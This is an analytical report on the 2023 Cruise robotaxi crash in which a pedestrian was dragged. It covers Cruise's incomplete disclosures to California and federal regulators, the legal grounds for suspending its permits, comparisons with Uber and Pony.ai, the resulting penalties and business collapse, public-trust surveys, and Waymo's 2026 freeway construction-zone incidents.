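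Staff then made small edits, changing "launching" to "deflecting" in the description of the Nissan's impact and adding that the pedestrian had passed "completely" through the Cruise car's lane before the Nissan hit her. Nobody suggested adding the second movement. The deputy general counsel, who had called that movement the biggest issue that morning, approved the draft, as did the communications director. The paralegal filed it at 2:37 p.m.

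Some staff told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the form only required an account of the collision. The employee who had set up the reporting process disagreed, but was on vacation when the crash happened. Quinn Emanuel also rejected the narrow reading, since the order explicitly required details of what happened after the crash.

The 10-day report got even less review, because no one else had to approve the filing if the paralegal decided that nothing had changed. The paralegal asked colleagues in a chat message whether there were any updates, "in particular, any status on the ped." An employee who dealt with the police replied, "Unfortunately no," referring only to the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to the whole question, found nothing new in the incident database, and reported to NHTSA that there were no updates. Forbes had already published a local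 politician's account of the dragging.

The 30-day report, filed in early November after the DMV suspended Cruise, was the first to mention the dragging. General Motors had pressed for a fuller account, and Cruise's chief legal officer told staff to make the report complete. The supervising lawyer still objected that this was unnecessary because Cruise was about to describe the dragging in a recall notice. The final version said that the car had pulled the person forward instead of "remaining stationary."

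Quinn Emanuel blamed the omissions in the first two reports on weak oversight of a paralegal. This explanation is convincing for the second report but less so for the first, as Koopman noted, because senior staff had read and approved the text. The paralegal didn't know the omitted fact, but at least one of the approvers did.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead regulators

The DMV concluded that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by leaving out the car's second movement. At a meeting on October 16, state officials told Cruise that it had misled them, and a highway patrol official argued that Cruise had a duty to disclose such things without being asked. The DMV said in its suspension order eight days later that it had learned of the second movement from another government agency.

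Quinn Emanuel agreed that Cruise should have explained the dragging, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Its best argument is that hiding the dragging from the DMV would have made little sense when Cruise disclosed it to two other groups of officials on the same day. Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA within hours and discussed it openly with San Francisco officials, whom some of its executives regarded as opponents likely to leak it. A Cruise manager also reported on October 16 that a DMV official accepted that Cruise had shown the department the full video, and complained only that Cruise had not gone over the end.

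There is also evidence against Cruise. One employee told Quinn Emanuel that a participant in the DMV briefing had called the company "kind of lucky" that the DMV didn't ask about the car moving. Another recalled hearing that they had "dodged a bullet." These accounts are mostly secondhand, and Quinn Emanuel reasoned that feeling relieved after a meeting doesn't prove that anyone went into it intending to deceive.

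That is correct, but Cruise could also have misled regulators after the briefings. Its staff may well have expected the video to show the DMV everything. By early afternoon, some of them knew that the regulators had missed the most important part, and the engineers had presented their full analysis to senior leaders. From then on, a phone call would have corrected the DMV's understanding. It is harder to blame a bad internet connection for Cruise leaving the mistake uncorrected for days, even if nobody planned to.

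The communications chief believed that Cruise owed a full account to regulators but not to the press. Senior staff knowingly let a false statement to reporters stand, so they were willing to mislead the public about the dragging. This makes it harder to accept their assurances that they didn't want to mislead the DMV, but it doesn't prove that they did want to.

Quinn Emanuel's finding also deserves some caution because of who paid for it. The law firm relied mainly on Cruise's documents and staff, described its review as unfinished, and reached its conclusion while federal prosecutors were still investigating. Koopman advised readers to assume that both reports present Cruise in the most favorable light possible. Still, the firm published much damaging material, including most of the evidence against its own conclusion.

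### Why nobody gave the full account

Whatever its intentions, Cruise focused on who had caused the first collision. The company had built its account around the Nissan before it learned of the dragging, and it kept that account afterward. At 8:28 a.m., more than four hours after the engineer's message, the head of government affairs emailed the DMV's director a summary of the crash that didn't mention the second movement. Telling regulators about the Nissan was reasonable, since it was true and much of the press had missed it. But the DMV needed to know both whether Cruise's car had caused the crash and whether it had behaved safely afterward.

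No one at Cruise was responsible for making sure that each agency got the full account. Different employees attended different briefings, and only the engineer attended all four video briefings. The chief legal officer attended the DMV briefing and later claimed not to have known about the dragging at any point during it. Senior leaders never brought the teams together to compare what each agency had heard. Doing so would have shown them that only the city's officials had asked about the dragging. Vogt and the chief operating officer ended the emergency response less than 24 hours after the crash.

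Finally, Cruise treated supplying evidence as the same as explaining it. Its staff knew where to look in the 45-second video, but officials seeing it for the first time had to watch nine small pictures at once over a connection that kept failing, with a disturbing injury partway through. Some Cruise participants suggested that DMV officials had looked away in shock before the dragging began. None of these problems would have mattered if someone from Cruise had told the officials that the car dragged the pedestrian.

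Quinn Emanuel recommended that Cruise put one person in charge during a crisis, create a small team to deal with regulators, interview remote assistance staff promptly, and correct its reports as new facts emerged. It also recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a senior safety official or an engineer approve every crash report. Cruise accepted all the recommendations.

The approval rule is the least convincing of these, at least on its own, because a lawyer who knew about the dragging had already approved a report that omitted it. A required field for what the car did between the first impact and its final stop would have been harder to overlook. It would also have forced Cruise to either disclose the second movement or make a false statement about it.

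## The legal grounds for suspending a permit, and how they were used

On October 24, 2023, 22 days after the dragging, the DMV suspended two of Cruise's permits. It issued a separate order for each, because the rules for deployed cars and test cars list different grounds. Both orders gave the same account of the crash, and each relied on one ground about the car's behavior and one about Cruise's disclosure:

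| Permit | Ground about the car | Ground about disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The vehicles are not safe for the public's operation | The company misrepresented safety information |
| Driverless testing | A practice requires immediate suspension for safety | An act or omission makes testing an unreasonable risk |

Any one of the four grounds was enough to suspend the permit it applied to. Cruise kept its third permit, which allowed testing with a safety driver.

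### What each ground requires

*Section 228.20* of the California Code of Regulations, then in force for deployed cars, allowed the DMV to suspend a permit immediately if it determined from the vehicles' performance that they were "not safe for the public's operation." The rule set no crash rate or minimum number of incidents. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which covers the deployment permit, cites only the car's second movement as evidence about performance. The department inferred from this movement that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a crash involves a pedestrian.

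"May lack the ability" is weaker than "not safe." In the testing order, California DMV (2023) wrote that it still had to determine whether the cars operated safely. On the same day, the DMV determined that Cruise's deployed cars were unsafe but left the question open for Cruise's driverless test cars, which the DMV suspected of the same fault. A lawyer could have used that difference at a hearing. The testing order was probably the more accurate description of what the DMV knew.

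The 2026 rules deal with this problem by replacing "not safe" with "imminent hazard." The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an imminent hazard as a condition that is substantially likely to cause or worsen a severe injury if the cars keep running until an investigation is finished. The DMV can therefore act before it knows the cause, but only if the likely harm is severe. This wording would make it harder to immediately suspend a fleet that only blocks traffic.

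The misrepresentation ground applies if a company "has misrepresented any information related to safety" of its technology. The text doesn't mention intent, so Quinn Emanuel's finding that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead would not have settled the matter. It is less clear whether leaving something out counts as misrepresenting it. The DMV treated it that way, faulting Cruise because it "failed to disclose" the pullover. Cruise could have answered that it disclosed the pullover by playing the video. In the report that Cruise filed, Quinn Emanuel explains the basis for the suspension by quoting only the two testing grounds, neither of which contains the word "misrepresented."

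The third ground, in *Section 227.42* of the California Code of Regulations, covers any "act or omission" by a company, its employees or its contractors that makes its testing an unreasonable risk to the public. This ground fits a failure to disclose better, but the DMV has to connect that failure to a danger. The DMV argued that Cruise's omission had kept it from evaluating the cars effectively and in time. That is a good argument for an agency that gets most of its evidence from the company, though it could apply to almost any safety fact a company withholds.

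The fourth ground is the only mandatory one. The DMV "shall immediately suspend" a testing permit if a company is engaging in a practice that makes suspension necessary for people's safety on the road. The DMV had one crash as evidence, by a car operating under the other permit. Although "practice" suggests something repeated, a programmed response is a practice even if the situation that triggers it has come up only once. It would be unfair to suspend one human driver's license because of another driver's mistake, but cars that share software also share its programmed responses.

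### Who has to prove what

The DMV normally gives a company 30 days' notice before suspending a deployment permit and 15 days' notice for a testing permit. Under Section 228.22 of the California Code of Regulations, a company that promptly requests a hearing on a deployment permit can keep operating until the DMV decides.

An immediate suspension takes effect before any hearing. Cruise had to stop at once, and police could impound any car it kept running. It had five days to request a hearing on the deployment permit, and the DMV then had to hold that hearing within 21 days. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing on the testing permit, under *Section 227.44* of the California Code of Regulations. Neither request would have allowed Cruise to put its cars back on the road in the meantime.

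The DMV has to state its grounds for suspending a deployment permit, but at the hearing the company must "show cause why the suspension should not be continued," which means giving reasons to end it. The company bears a similar burden when it first applies, since California Vehicle Code's *Section 38750* (2019) requires it to submit enough information and testing to satisfy the DMV that its cars are safe.

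The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Nobody could establish how much of the crash video DMV officials had seen on October 3. Because Cruise had to show cause, that uncertainty would probably have helped the DMV, whereas it would have helped Cruise if the DMV had needed to prove that Cruise withheld the ending.

The hearing is also a limited check on the department, because the DMV's director or an employee the director appoints conducts it. On the morning of the suspension, Cruise's chief executive, Vogt, appealed directly to the director by phone, which he later called a "Hail Mary." Cruise received the order by email at 10:28 a.m., as the DMV announced it publicly. Cruise did not contest the order and soon paused its driverless cars nationwide.

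To get its permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies that led to the suspension. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no time limit and left the decision to the department's satisfaction. The DMV also sent Cruise eight requests. Five concerned the crash and the safety of the cars:

- a root-cause analysis of the crash
- the changes Cruise had made, with a demonstration of how it had tested them
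- changes to its safety procedures and its analysis of hazards to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users
- updated training on those procedures
- a full analysis of whether the car's movement after its first stop was an unreasonable risk

Two more asked why Cruise had not initially shared complete, unedited data and what it had changed so that it would in future. The last asked for everything Cruise had given NHTSA for its investigation.

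The 2026 rules make it easier to penalize poor disclosure. With 30 days' notice, the California DMV can now suspend, revoke or restrict a deployment permit over misleading information in any submission. The old rule covered only the permit application. Failing to answer a request for information is also grounds for these penalties.

### Uber and Pony.ai

Arizona had no comparable list of grounds when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe on March 18, 2018. Eight days later, before police and federal investigators had finished their work, Governor Doug Ducey wrote to Uber's chief executive. He called the death an "unquestionable failure" to meet the expectation that companies testing in the state put public safety first (Fortune, 2018). The evidence he cited was a video released by the police, which he called "disturbing and alarming," according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Governor directs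 ADOT to suspend Uber's ability to test autonomous cars*.

Ducey directed the state transportation department to stop Uber from testing or operating self-driving cars on Arizona's public roads. Transport Topics' *Arizona Suspends Uber's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* described the suspension as indefinite. Uber had already halted its tests in every city, so the suspension mainly took away its power to decide when to resume in Arizona. An "expectation" of safety let the governor act quickly, but the standard is so vague that a company would find it hard to contest or to show that it had met it.

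The closest precedent for the Cruise suspension is the DMV's suspension of Pony.ai's driverless testing permit on November 19, 2021, California's first suspension of such a permit. It took effect immediately and followed a crash without injuries in Fremont on October 28. A driverless Pony.ai test car turned right, began a lane change to the left, and hit a center divider and the traffic sign on it, according to the company's crash report, which The Robot Report quoted. South China Morning Post's *California suspends Pony.ai's driverless testing permit after solo collision* noted that it was unclear what aspect of the crash had prompted the suspension.

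The California State Assembly paper describes the fault that federal investigators found. Rounding in computer calculations creates tiny discrepancies, and one of Pony.ai's diagnostic checks could wrongly flag a harmless one as a location error. This false alarm shut down the automated driving system while the car was moving, with nobody there to take over, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. The DMV could already see, without knowing the cause, that something was seriously wrong with a car that had driven into a fixed object on its own.

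In 2022 Pony.ai also lost its permit to test with safety drivers, this time without a crash. The Robot Report wrote that the DMV had concerns about the driving records of three of the company's 71 safety drivers. California required safety drivers to have three years of driving experience, at most one penalty point on their license, and no drunk-driving offense in the previous ten years. The three were only 4% of the company's safety drivers, but safety drivers are the main protection against software that isn't ready to drive alone, and their records are easy to check.

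| Case | Trigger | Evidence when the state acted | Time from crash | What the company had to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Pedestrian killed | Police video, with investigations unfinished | 8 days | All testing and operation in Arizona | Indefinite suspension |
| Pony.ai, 2021 | Car hit a divider and sign | Crash report from the company | 22 days | Driverless testing | Corrected software; the company returned only with safety drivers |
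| Pony.ai, 2022 | Safety drivers' records | Records of three drivers | No crash | Testing with safety drivers | Permit restored by the end of the year |
| Cruise, 2023 | Pedestrian dragged, and Cruise's omission of it | Crash video and meetings with Cruise | 22 days | Deployment and driverless testing | Permits never restored |

### Whether the dragging or the omission decided the Cruise case

Pony.ai's 2021 suspension is the best evidence that the dragging alone would have been enough for the DMV to suspend a permit. The DMV suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing because a car hit a road sign, and it had at least as much reason to act when a car dragged a trapped woman 20 feet.

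Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, which also suggests that the dragging was the DMV's main concern. The "act or omission" ground in the testing rules applies to that permit too, so the DMV could have suspended all three permits if its main concern had been lost trust in Cruise. It stopped only the cars that had no driver to prevent a second movement. Most of the reinstatement requests were also about the crash and safety. When Cruise's chief legal officer summarized the DMV's concerns for a colleague, the summary listed the car's failure to distinguish a person from an object before Cruise's failure to emphasize the second movement.

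The main reason to think the omission decided the outcome is timing. The DMV had the complete 45-second video on October 13 but let Cruise's cars run for another 11 days, which is hard to explain if they posed an immediate danger. On October 16, after the meeting at which officials accused Cruise of misleading them, a DMV official told a Cruise manager that the department wanted to close out the incident before moving on to Cruise's expansion plan. A week later, a political consultant for Cruise passed on word from the governor's office that the DMV was furious, did not believe it had seen the full video, and was considering revocation.

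The delay is weaker evidence than it looks. The DMV also took 22 days to suspend Pony.ai, apparently without any dispute over a video, so it may simply take about three weeks to reach such a decision. NHTSA, which received Pony.ai's first report 15 days after the crash, did open an inquiry into whether the company had met its federal reporting duties. The reports of anger are secondhand at best, and they come from Cruise's side, which had some reason to attribute the suspension to offended officials rather than to a dangerous car.

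The dragging alone would probably have led to some action, and the omission probably made that action harsher. The DMV could not yet order a partial restriction, so the alternative to suspension was another voluntary arrangement like the fleet cut of August 2023. That would have meant relying on Cruise to explain the fault, describe the fix and report any recurrence, and by mid-October the DMV no longer trusted what Cruise told it. The DMV connected the two problems in the deployment order, where its explanation of the misrepresentation ground repeated that the cars might not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians.

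### Two ways to get a suspension wrong

In the company's public defense, a Cruise spokesperson told KQED that the crash was an "extremely rare event." Government Fleet reported Cruise's claim that more than 5 million miles of driving showed its cars to be safer than a human benchmark. This argument deserves an answer because suspending a safe service can also hurt people, if passengers switch to more dangerous human drivers.

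Suppose p is the probability that a fleet has a serious fault. Let D be the harm that a suspension would prevent if the fault exists, and S the harm it would cause if the fleet is safe. Suspending causes less expected harm than waiting if pD is greater than (1 − p)S, which is the same as

p > S / (S + D).

If D is nine times S, a 10% chance of a serious fault is enough to justify suspending a permit. A regulator can therefore reasonably suspend one on the ground that the cars "may" be unsafe.

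S was close to zero for Pony.ai. The recall covered three vehicles, which would drive 9,000 miles a month in total if each drove 100 miles a day. Human drivers would have about 0.04 injury crashes over that distance, so even perfect cars would prevent almost none. The harm from suspension was mostly the delay to Pony.ai's testing. This may also be a good reason for the rules to require immediate suspension of dangerous testing but make it optional for a deployed service.

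For Waymo in 2026, S is much larger. At its recent mileage, stopping every car nationwide for a month could cause up to 49 more injury crashes if the cars were safe. The true number would be lower, since some passengers would take a bus or stay home, but a regulator would still need a much more serious or more probable danger to justify a complete shutdown.

Cruise ran a larger service than Pony.ai but had no reliable evidence that its cars prevented crashes, so the DMV had little reason to believe that removing them would make the streets more dangerous.

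The calculation leaves out some harms. Blind and disabled passengers may lose a service they rely on, and a temporary suspension can become permanent if the company's investors give up. The harm from suspending a safe fleet also grows with each week it stays off the road. That is a good argument for a deadline on the DMV's review of a proposed fix, since the 21-day limit applies only to holding a hearing.

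Leaving a dangerous fleet running is also a more visible error than suspending a safe one. When a dangerous fleet harms someone, the victim can be identified, and legislators will ask why nobody stopped the cars. Suspending a safe fleet leads to additional crashes among human drivers across the city, but nobody traces them back to the decision. This difference could make regulators too quick to suspend, though there is little sign of that in California, where the DMV had taken permits away from only two companies by June 2026.

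### Why one crash can outweigh millions of miles

Cruise's 5 million miles provided some evidence about how its cars handled ordinary driving, but they included almost no tests of what a car does after hitting someone who is lying in the road.

Suppose a regulator initially sees a 5% chance that the software has a fault that makes the car drive on after 80% of such collisions, instead of the 1% expected without the fault. Millions of miles without such a collision are equally likely in both cases, so they leave the 5% unchanged. Then such a collision happens, and the car drives on. The probability of this happening with the fault present is 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04, and with the fault absent it is 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0095. The chance that the fault exists is now 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0095), or about 81%.

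The mileage still helps estimate how soon the fault might hurt someone again. One pedestrian injury in 5 million miles suggests that a fleet driving a million miles a month would injure a pedestrian about once every five months. But the 95% interval for Cruise's rate ran from about one injury a month to one every 17 years at that mileage. A regulator that knows a fault probably exists, but can't tell whether it will hurt someone next month or in the next decade, has a good case for stopping the cars until the company fixes it.

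Most crashes are much weaker evidence about a robotaxi's software. When a speeding driver hits a robotaxi from behind at a red light, the crash is about as likely with good software as with bad, so it should barely change anyone's opinion of the software. In the Cruise crash, the first impact was also fairly weak evidence, because a human driver might well have hit the pedestrian too, but an alert human would have stopped and checked before making the car's second movement, which makes that movement strong evidence. Vogt asked the DMV's director by phone whether it was right to suspend a permit over a "human led accident." This would have been a strong objection if the DMV had relied on the first impact, but both orders rest on what the car did after it had stopped.

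People can read too much into a single event. Once investigators know every detail of a crash, they can easily think of a fault that would explain it, and people can adjust numbers like the 80% and 1% in the calculation to fit a conclusion. A better check is whether the same software would do the same thing again in the same circumstances. Nine days after the suspension, Cruise filed a recall notice for 950 of its automated driving systems, acknowledging that they could try to pull over after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

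## What the disclosure failure cost Cruise and did to trust

Cruise paid three government penalties over the October 2023 crash, all for what it told regulators and the public rather than for how its car drove. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of Cruise's business losses.

| Date | Consequence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| November 2, 2023 | Cruise filed a recall of 950 automated driving systems | None |
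| Late 2023 | The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff | None |
| June 20, 2024 | The CPUC accepted a settlement | $112,500 |
| September 26, 2024 | NHTSA signed a consent order, a binding settlement with the company | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise admitted a federal criminal charge | $500,000 |
| December 10, 2024 | General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business | None |

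General Motors announced its decision on December 10, 2024, in *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024), but the California State Assembly paper gives the date as October 2024. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) is dated November 2, while NHTSA's acknowledgment lists November 7, the day the agency posted the recall.

### Three penalties for poor reporting

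The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise on December 1, 2023, to explain why it should not be punished for providing incomplete information and making misleading public comments. The comments were in a blog post claiming that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with its regulators. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. The legal maximum was $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days during which Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). At a hearing in February 2024, the judge questioned why Cruise should pay less than that, and Cruise's president raised the offer on the spot, Local News Matters reported.

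The California Public Utilities Commission accepted the settlement on June 20, according to its *Monthly Activity Report* (2024). SFist (2024) noted that the commission declined a request from San Francisco's transportation agency to investigate the events independently and relied on the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise had paid for.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* penalized Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its one-day and 10-day reports. The order doesn't explain the amount, but the first report stayed uncorrected for 31 days and the second for 23, a total of 54 days. At today's maximum daily penalty of $27,874, that comes to almost exactly $1.5 million, so NHTSA may have charged about as much as it could for those two reports. Cruise also reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

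NHTSA also required Cruise to report regularly, for at least two years, on its mileage and vehicles by zip code, its software updates, its cars' known traffic violations, and the safety results that would lead it to expand or shrink its service. Outside researchers would like much of this information about every company, but NHTSA got little use out of Cruise's reports because the first one on operations was due in late November 2024, about two weeks before General Motors gave up on robotaxis.

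The criminal case undermined Cruise's defense the most. Quinn Emanuel had found in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. That November, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors are deferring the charge while Cruise meets terms that include a safety compliance program and annual reports for three years.

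The admission doesn't show who at Cruise intended what. The prosecutors' account of the day is close to Quinn Emanuel's, and companies sometimes admit to charges to avoid a trial. The admission also covers only the written report to NHTSA, so it doesn't settle the dispute over what the DMV saw. Still, Cruise could no longer point to Quinn Emanuel's finding as a complete answer.

### The fines against the commercial loss

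General Motors expected its restructuring of Cruise to save more than $1 billion a year. The three penalties together equal less than 19 hours of those savings. Cruise's settlement with the injured pedestrian, which SFist put at $8 million, was nearly four times their total.

Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* reported that Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 on less than $500 million in revenue. Cruise had incurred most of those losses before the crash, so they weren't a cost of the disclosure failure. Afterward, it lost the chance to earn the money back. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, reported that investors had valued the company at around $30 billion in early 2021. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that as late as June 2023, General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra,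 repeated a forecast that Cruise could generate $50 billion in revenue by 2030. Both figures were hopes, so neither is money that the omission destroyed.

Even so, fines of this size would give a company little reason to report an embarrassing fact, and the threat of losing its permits would give it much more.

### Whether the omission ended the business

The best argument that the omission did more damage than the crash is that Cruise fixed the software quickly but never got its driverless permits back. By the time NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Cruise had already sent its test cars with safety drivers an update that it said would have kept the car still on October 2. Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in other states, telling NHTSA that it needed to "earn public trust" and that no new incident had prompted the decision. By the time of the Quinn Emanuel report, 11 employees who had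 been directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators had left. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* quoted the company's apology for "breaching the trust of our regulators, the media, and the public."

Cruise might not have resumed driverless service quickly even if it had given a full account of the dragging. Pony.ai also corrected its software, apparently without a dispute over disclosure, and still returned only with safety drivers.

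General Motors also didn't give up on Cruise when California suspended it. In 2024 EVMagz carried the news that it would put another $850 million into Cruise so that tests could resume. That autumn, Cruise was restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. When General Motors did stop, more than 13 months after the suspension, it cited the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive" market. It had an obvious motive to prefer that explanation to one about a scandal, but there is other evidence for it:

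- **Cost.** Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, reported that every American automaker except Tesla had now quit robotaxis. A company evidently didn't need a disclosure scandal to decide that the business cost too much.
- **General Motors' finances.** Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) noted that the company was also scaling back its plans for electric vehicles, so Cruise wasn't the only expensive bet it was reducing.

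These explanations are partly connected to the suspension. Waymo was expanding while Cruise's driverless cars were off the road, so some of the competition General Motors cited had grown because Cruise was absent. Without a driverless service, Cruise also had almost no way to reduce its losses with fares.

Earlier street incidents matter less than the disclosure failure. In June 2022, a software bug made about a dozen Cruise cars stop in one intersection and block traffic for hours. Anonymous sources told Welch that General Motors executives questioned whether Cruise's processes were good enough, and that some at Cruise wanted fewer cars in parts of San Francisco. Vogt dismissed the concerns, and later told staff that Cruise should stand up to regulators the way Elon Musk does. This history helps explain why officials had little patience by October 2023. But the incidents hadn't stopped the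 CPUC from approving Cruise's expansion that August, and the DMV had responded to further incidents by asking for a smaller fleet.

Cruise's cars may also have had wider trouble with pedestrians. Before the suspension, NHTSA opened an investigation based on two reported crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars moving too close to people in crosswalks. Four events are too few to show that Cruise's technology was worse than Waymo's, but they are some reason to look for faults beyond the one in the recall.

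On this evidence, the omission probably contributed more than the crash to Cruise losing its leaders and its standing in California. It explains General Motors' exit less well. Even if Cruise had described the dragging on October 3, it would probably still have faced a suspension, and General Motors would still have had to decide how long to keep funding a service that was losing money and falling behind Waymo.

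### How regulators stopped relying on Cruise

Cruise's usual practice after an incident was to show regulators a video and answer their questions. This saved everyone time, but it relied on Cruise to make sure officials noticed what mattered. The Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed shows how this practice failed over two weeks.

By October 13, when Cruise showed the DMV a recording the department didn't want, Cruise staff thought the department's tone "felt very mistrustful." Three days later, a meeting about other business turned into an argument about the October 3 briefing. An official from the California Highway Patrol, which had attended that briefing with the DMV, told Cruise it had an "affirmative duty" to tell the agencies things even if they did not ask.

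Cruise's vice president of global government affairs answered that the company had shown the full video. California did not then require companies to report deployed cars' crashes in writing, so the officials had been relying on an unwritten expectation.

That evening, the vice president spoke to a highway patrol official, who said the officials felt "punked" but eventually apologized for the tone of the meeting. The vice president believed the relationship was repaired and wrote to colleagues that regulators "rely on us a lot more than we anticipate." The DMV suspended Cruise eight days later.

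From then on, regulators wrote their demands into the DMV's conditions for reinstatement, the CPUC settlement (which required collision reports) and the federal order. California's 2026 data rules then extended written requirements to every company, including those that had never misled anyone.

### What the legislature changed

California's legislature passed AB 1777, a bill by Assemblymember Ting, in 2024. The Assembly paper traces the law to the concerns of San Francisco's public safety officials rather than to Cruise's silence. The officials' complaints began well before the dragging.

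The law's contents fit that origin. Besides the emergency phone line, the no-go zones and the police notices, it requires a way for remote staff to immobilize a car and, in some cars, a two-way voice link for first responders. It also lets emergency officials move a car themselves. These provisions are about controlling cars on the street. Although the dragging may have made the bill easier to pass, nothing in it would have required Cruise to tell the DMV what its car did after the first impact. The DMV addressed that gap itself in the reporting rules it began drafting in August 2024.

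### What surveys show about public trust

AAA, a motoring association, has repeatedly asked US drivers whether they would trust a fully self-driving vehicle or be afraid to ride in one. Trade and local outlets reported the results: Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017), Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* for 2022 and 2023, and KQAK's *AAA* for 2024 and 2025.

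| Survey | Afraid | Would trust | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | About 75% | 19% | 4% |
| 2017, apparently a second survey | 63% | | |
| 2019 | Over 70% | | |
| 2022 | 55% | | |
| 2023 | 68% | 9% | About 25% |
| 2024 | | 9% | |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% | 26% |

The Cruise crash could not have caused the 13-point jump in fear between 2022 and 2023, because AAA releases this survey early in the year and the 2023 answers came months before the crash. CarList's article discussed Tesla's driver-assistance system, which is not a robotaxi, as a prominent part of the debate. By 2025, fear had fallen by 7 points. The fall is probably real, since chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about 4 points if each survey had about 1,000 respondents. Trust might have recovered faster without Cruise, but there is no sign that Cruise added lasting damage to what was already there.

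The rise in fear between 2017 and 2019 is easier to connect to a crash, because an Uber test car killed a pedestrian during that period.

A longer and less encouraging study, *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026), found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over the period and more comfortable with automated trains and subways. Comfort with privately owned self-driving cars also fell, which suggests a cause broader than Cruise. All of these surveys are national, and many respondents had probably never seen a robotaxi, so the surveys could easily miss a change of opinion in San Francisco.

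### What happened to Waymo

Regulators did not hold Cruise's conduct against Waymo. On November 8, 2023, two weeks after the suspension, the CPUC rejected San Francisco's request to reconsider Waymo's approval for citywide paid service. The city's matching request about Cruise was still pending the following June. NBC Bay Area reported that Waymo kept running driverless cars inside and outside California while Cruise could not.

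Passengers kept riding as well. The California Public Utilities Commission counted more than two million driverless miles in the three months to May 2024, continuing an upward trend while Cruise had no driverless permits. By September 2025, Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in the state. Some of that growth may have come from Cruise's former customers, and ridership doesn't measure the views of people who refuse to ride. But the growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of trust in driverless cars.

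Political support is harder to measure. Legislators gave police and firefighters more control over the cars but left permits with the two state agencies, and the DMV expanded the area where Waymo may operate in 2025. Most of the complaints that persisted were old ones about blocked streets and emergency crews. Cruise's omission did lasting damage mainly to Cruise, although its competitors must now file more reports.

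## Partial restrictions, recalls and the test of whether a fix works

Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, but the DMV had no formal power milder than suspending or revoking the company's permit, as the California State Assembly paper explains. The DMV therefore negotiated with Cruise to halve its fleet.

Halving the fleet was a reasonable response to blocked streets, because half as many cars should get stuck about half as often. But it didn't change how each car drove, including what it did after hitting someone, and the dragging happened less than two months later. The cut was also voluntary, so the DMV could enforce it only by threatening the suspension it had chosen to avoid.

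### What the DMV can order now

The April 2026 rules let California DMV impose this kind of restriction without the company's agreement. It can order a company to run fewer cars, shrink its operational design domain (by area, road type or weather, for example), operate for fewer hours, or put a safety driver or support staff back in the car. The list is open-ended, so the department could presumably cap speeds as well. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can impose a limit immediately if the cars pose an "imminent hazard." Like an immediate suspension, that limit stays in force while the company waits for a hearing.

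To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has dealt with the problem. Once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. The rules don't require a specific number of successful trials or a test by anyone outside the company, and they set no deadline for the DMV's decision. One provision requires the DMV only to verify that the company "has described" how it addressed the deficiencies, which, read literally, means checking paperwork. In practice the DMV can demand more, because it decides when it is satisfied.

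A company may therefore face a lower fixed requirement for regaining permission to use a type of road than for adding it. Adding freeways to an existing deployment permit requires 25,000 more test miles and a description of an updated safety case, while regaining them after a restriction requires no set mileage. This is partly reasonable, because 25,000 freeway miles might include very few examples of the original problem. But it means the standard of proof has to be settled case by case, and Waymo's freeway service was the first major test of this approach.

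### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and the agency published, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. The company limited its freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures.

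On May 18, seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones marking the closure. Waymo gave two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause suggests that a car could detect a closed lane and still enter it to avoid another hazard.

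One passenger that day, Elliot Slade, told a local television station that the car had sped up to 70 miles per hour in the construction lane, toward what looked like trucks and police. He said "no one was picking up" when the couple in the car needed help, according to The Washington Times (2026). The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighborhood, where a company representative called them.

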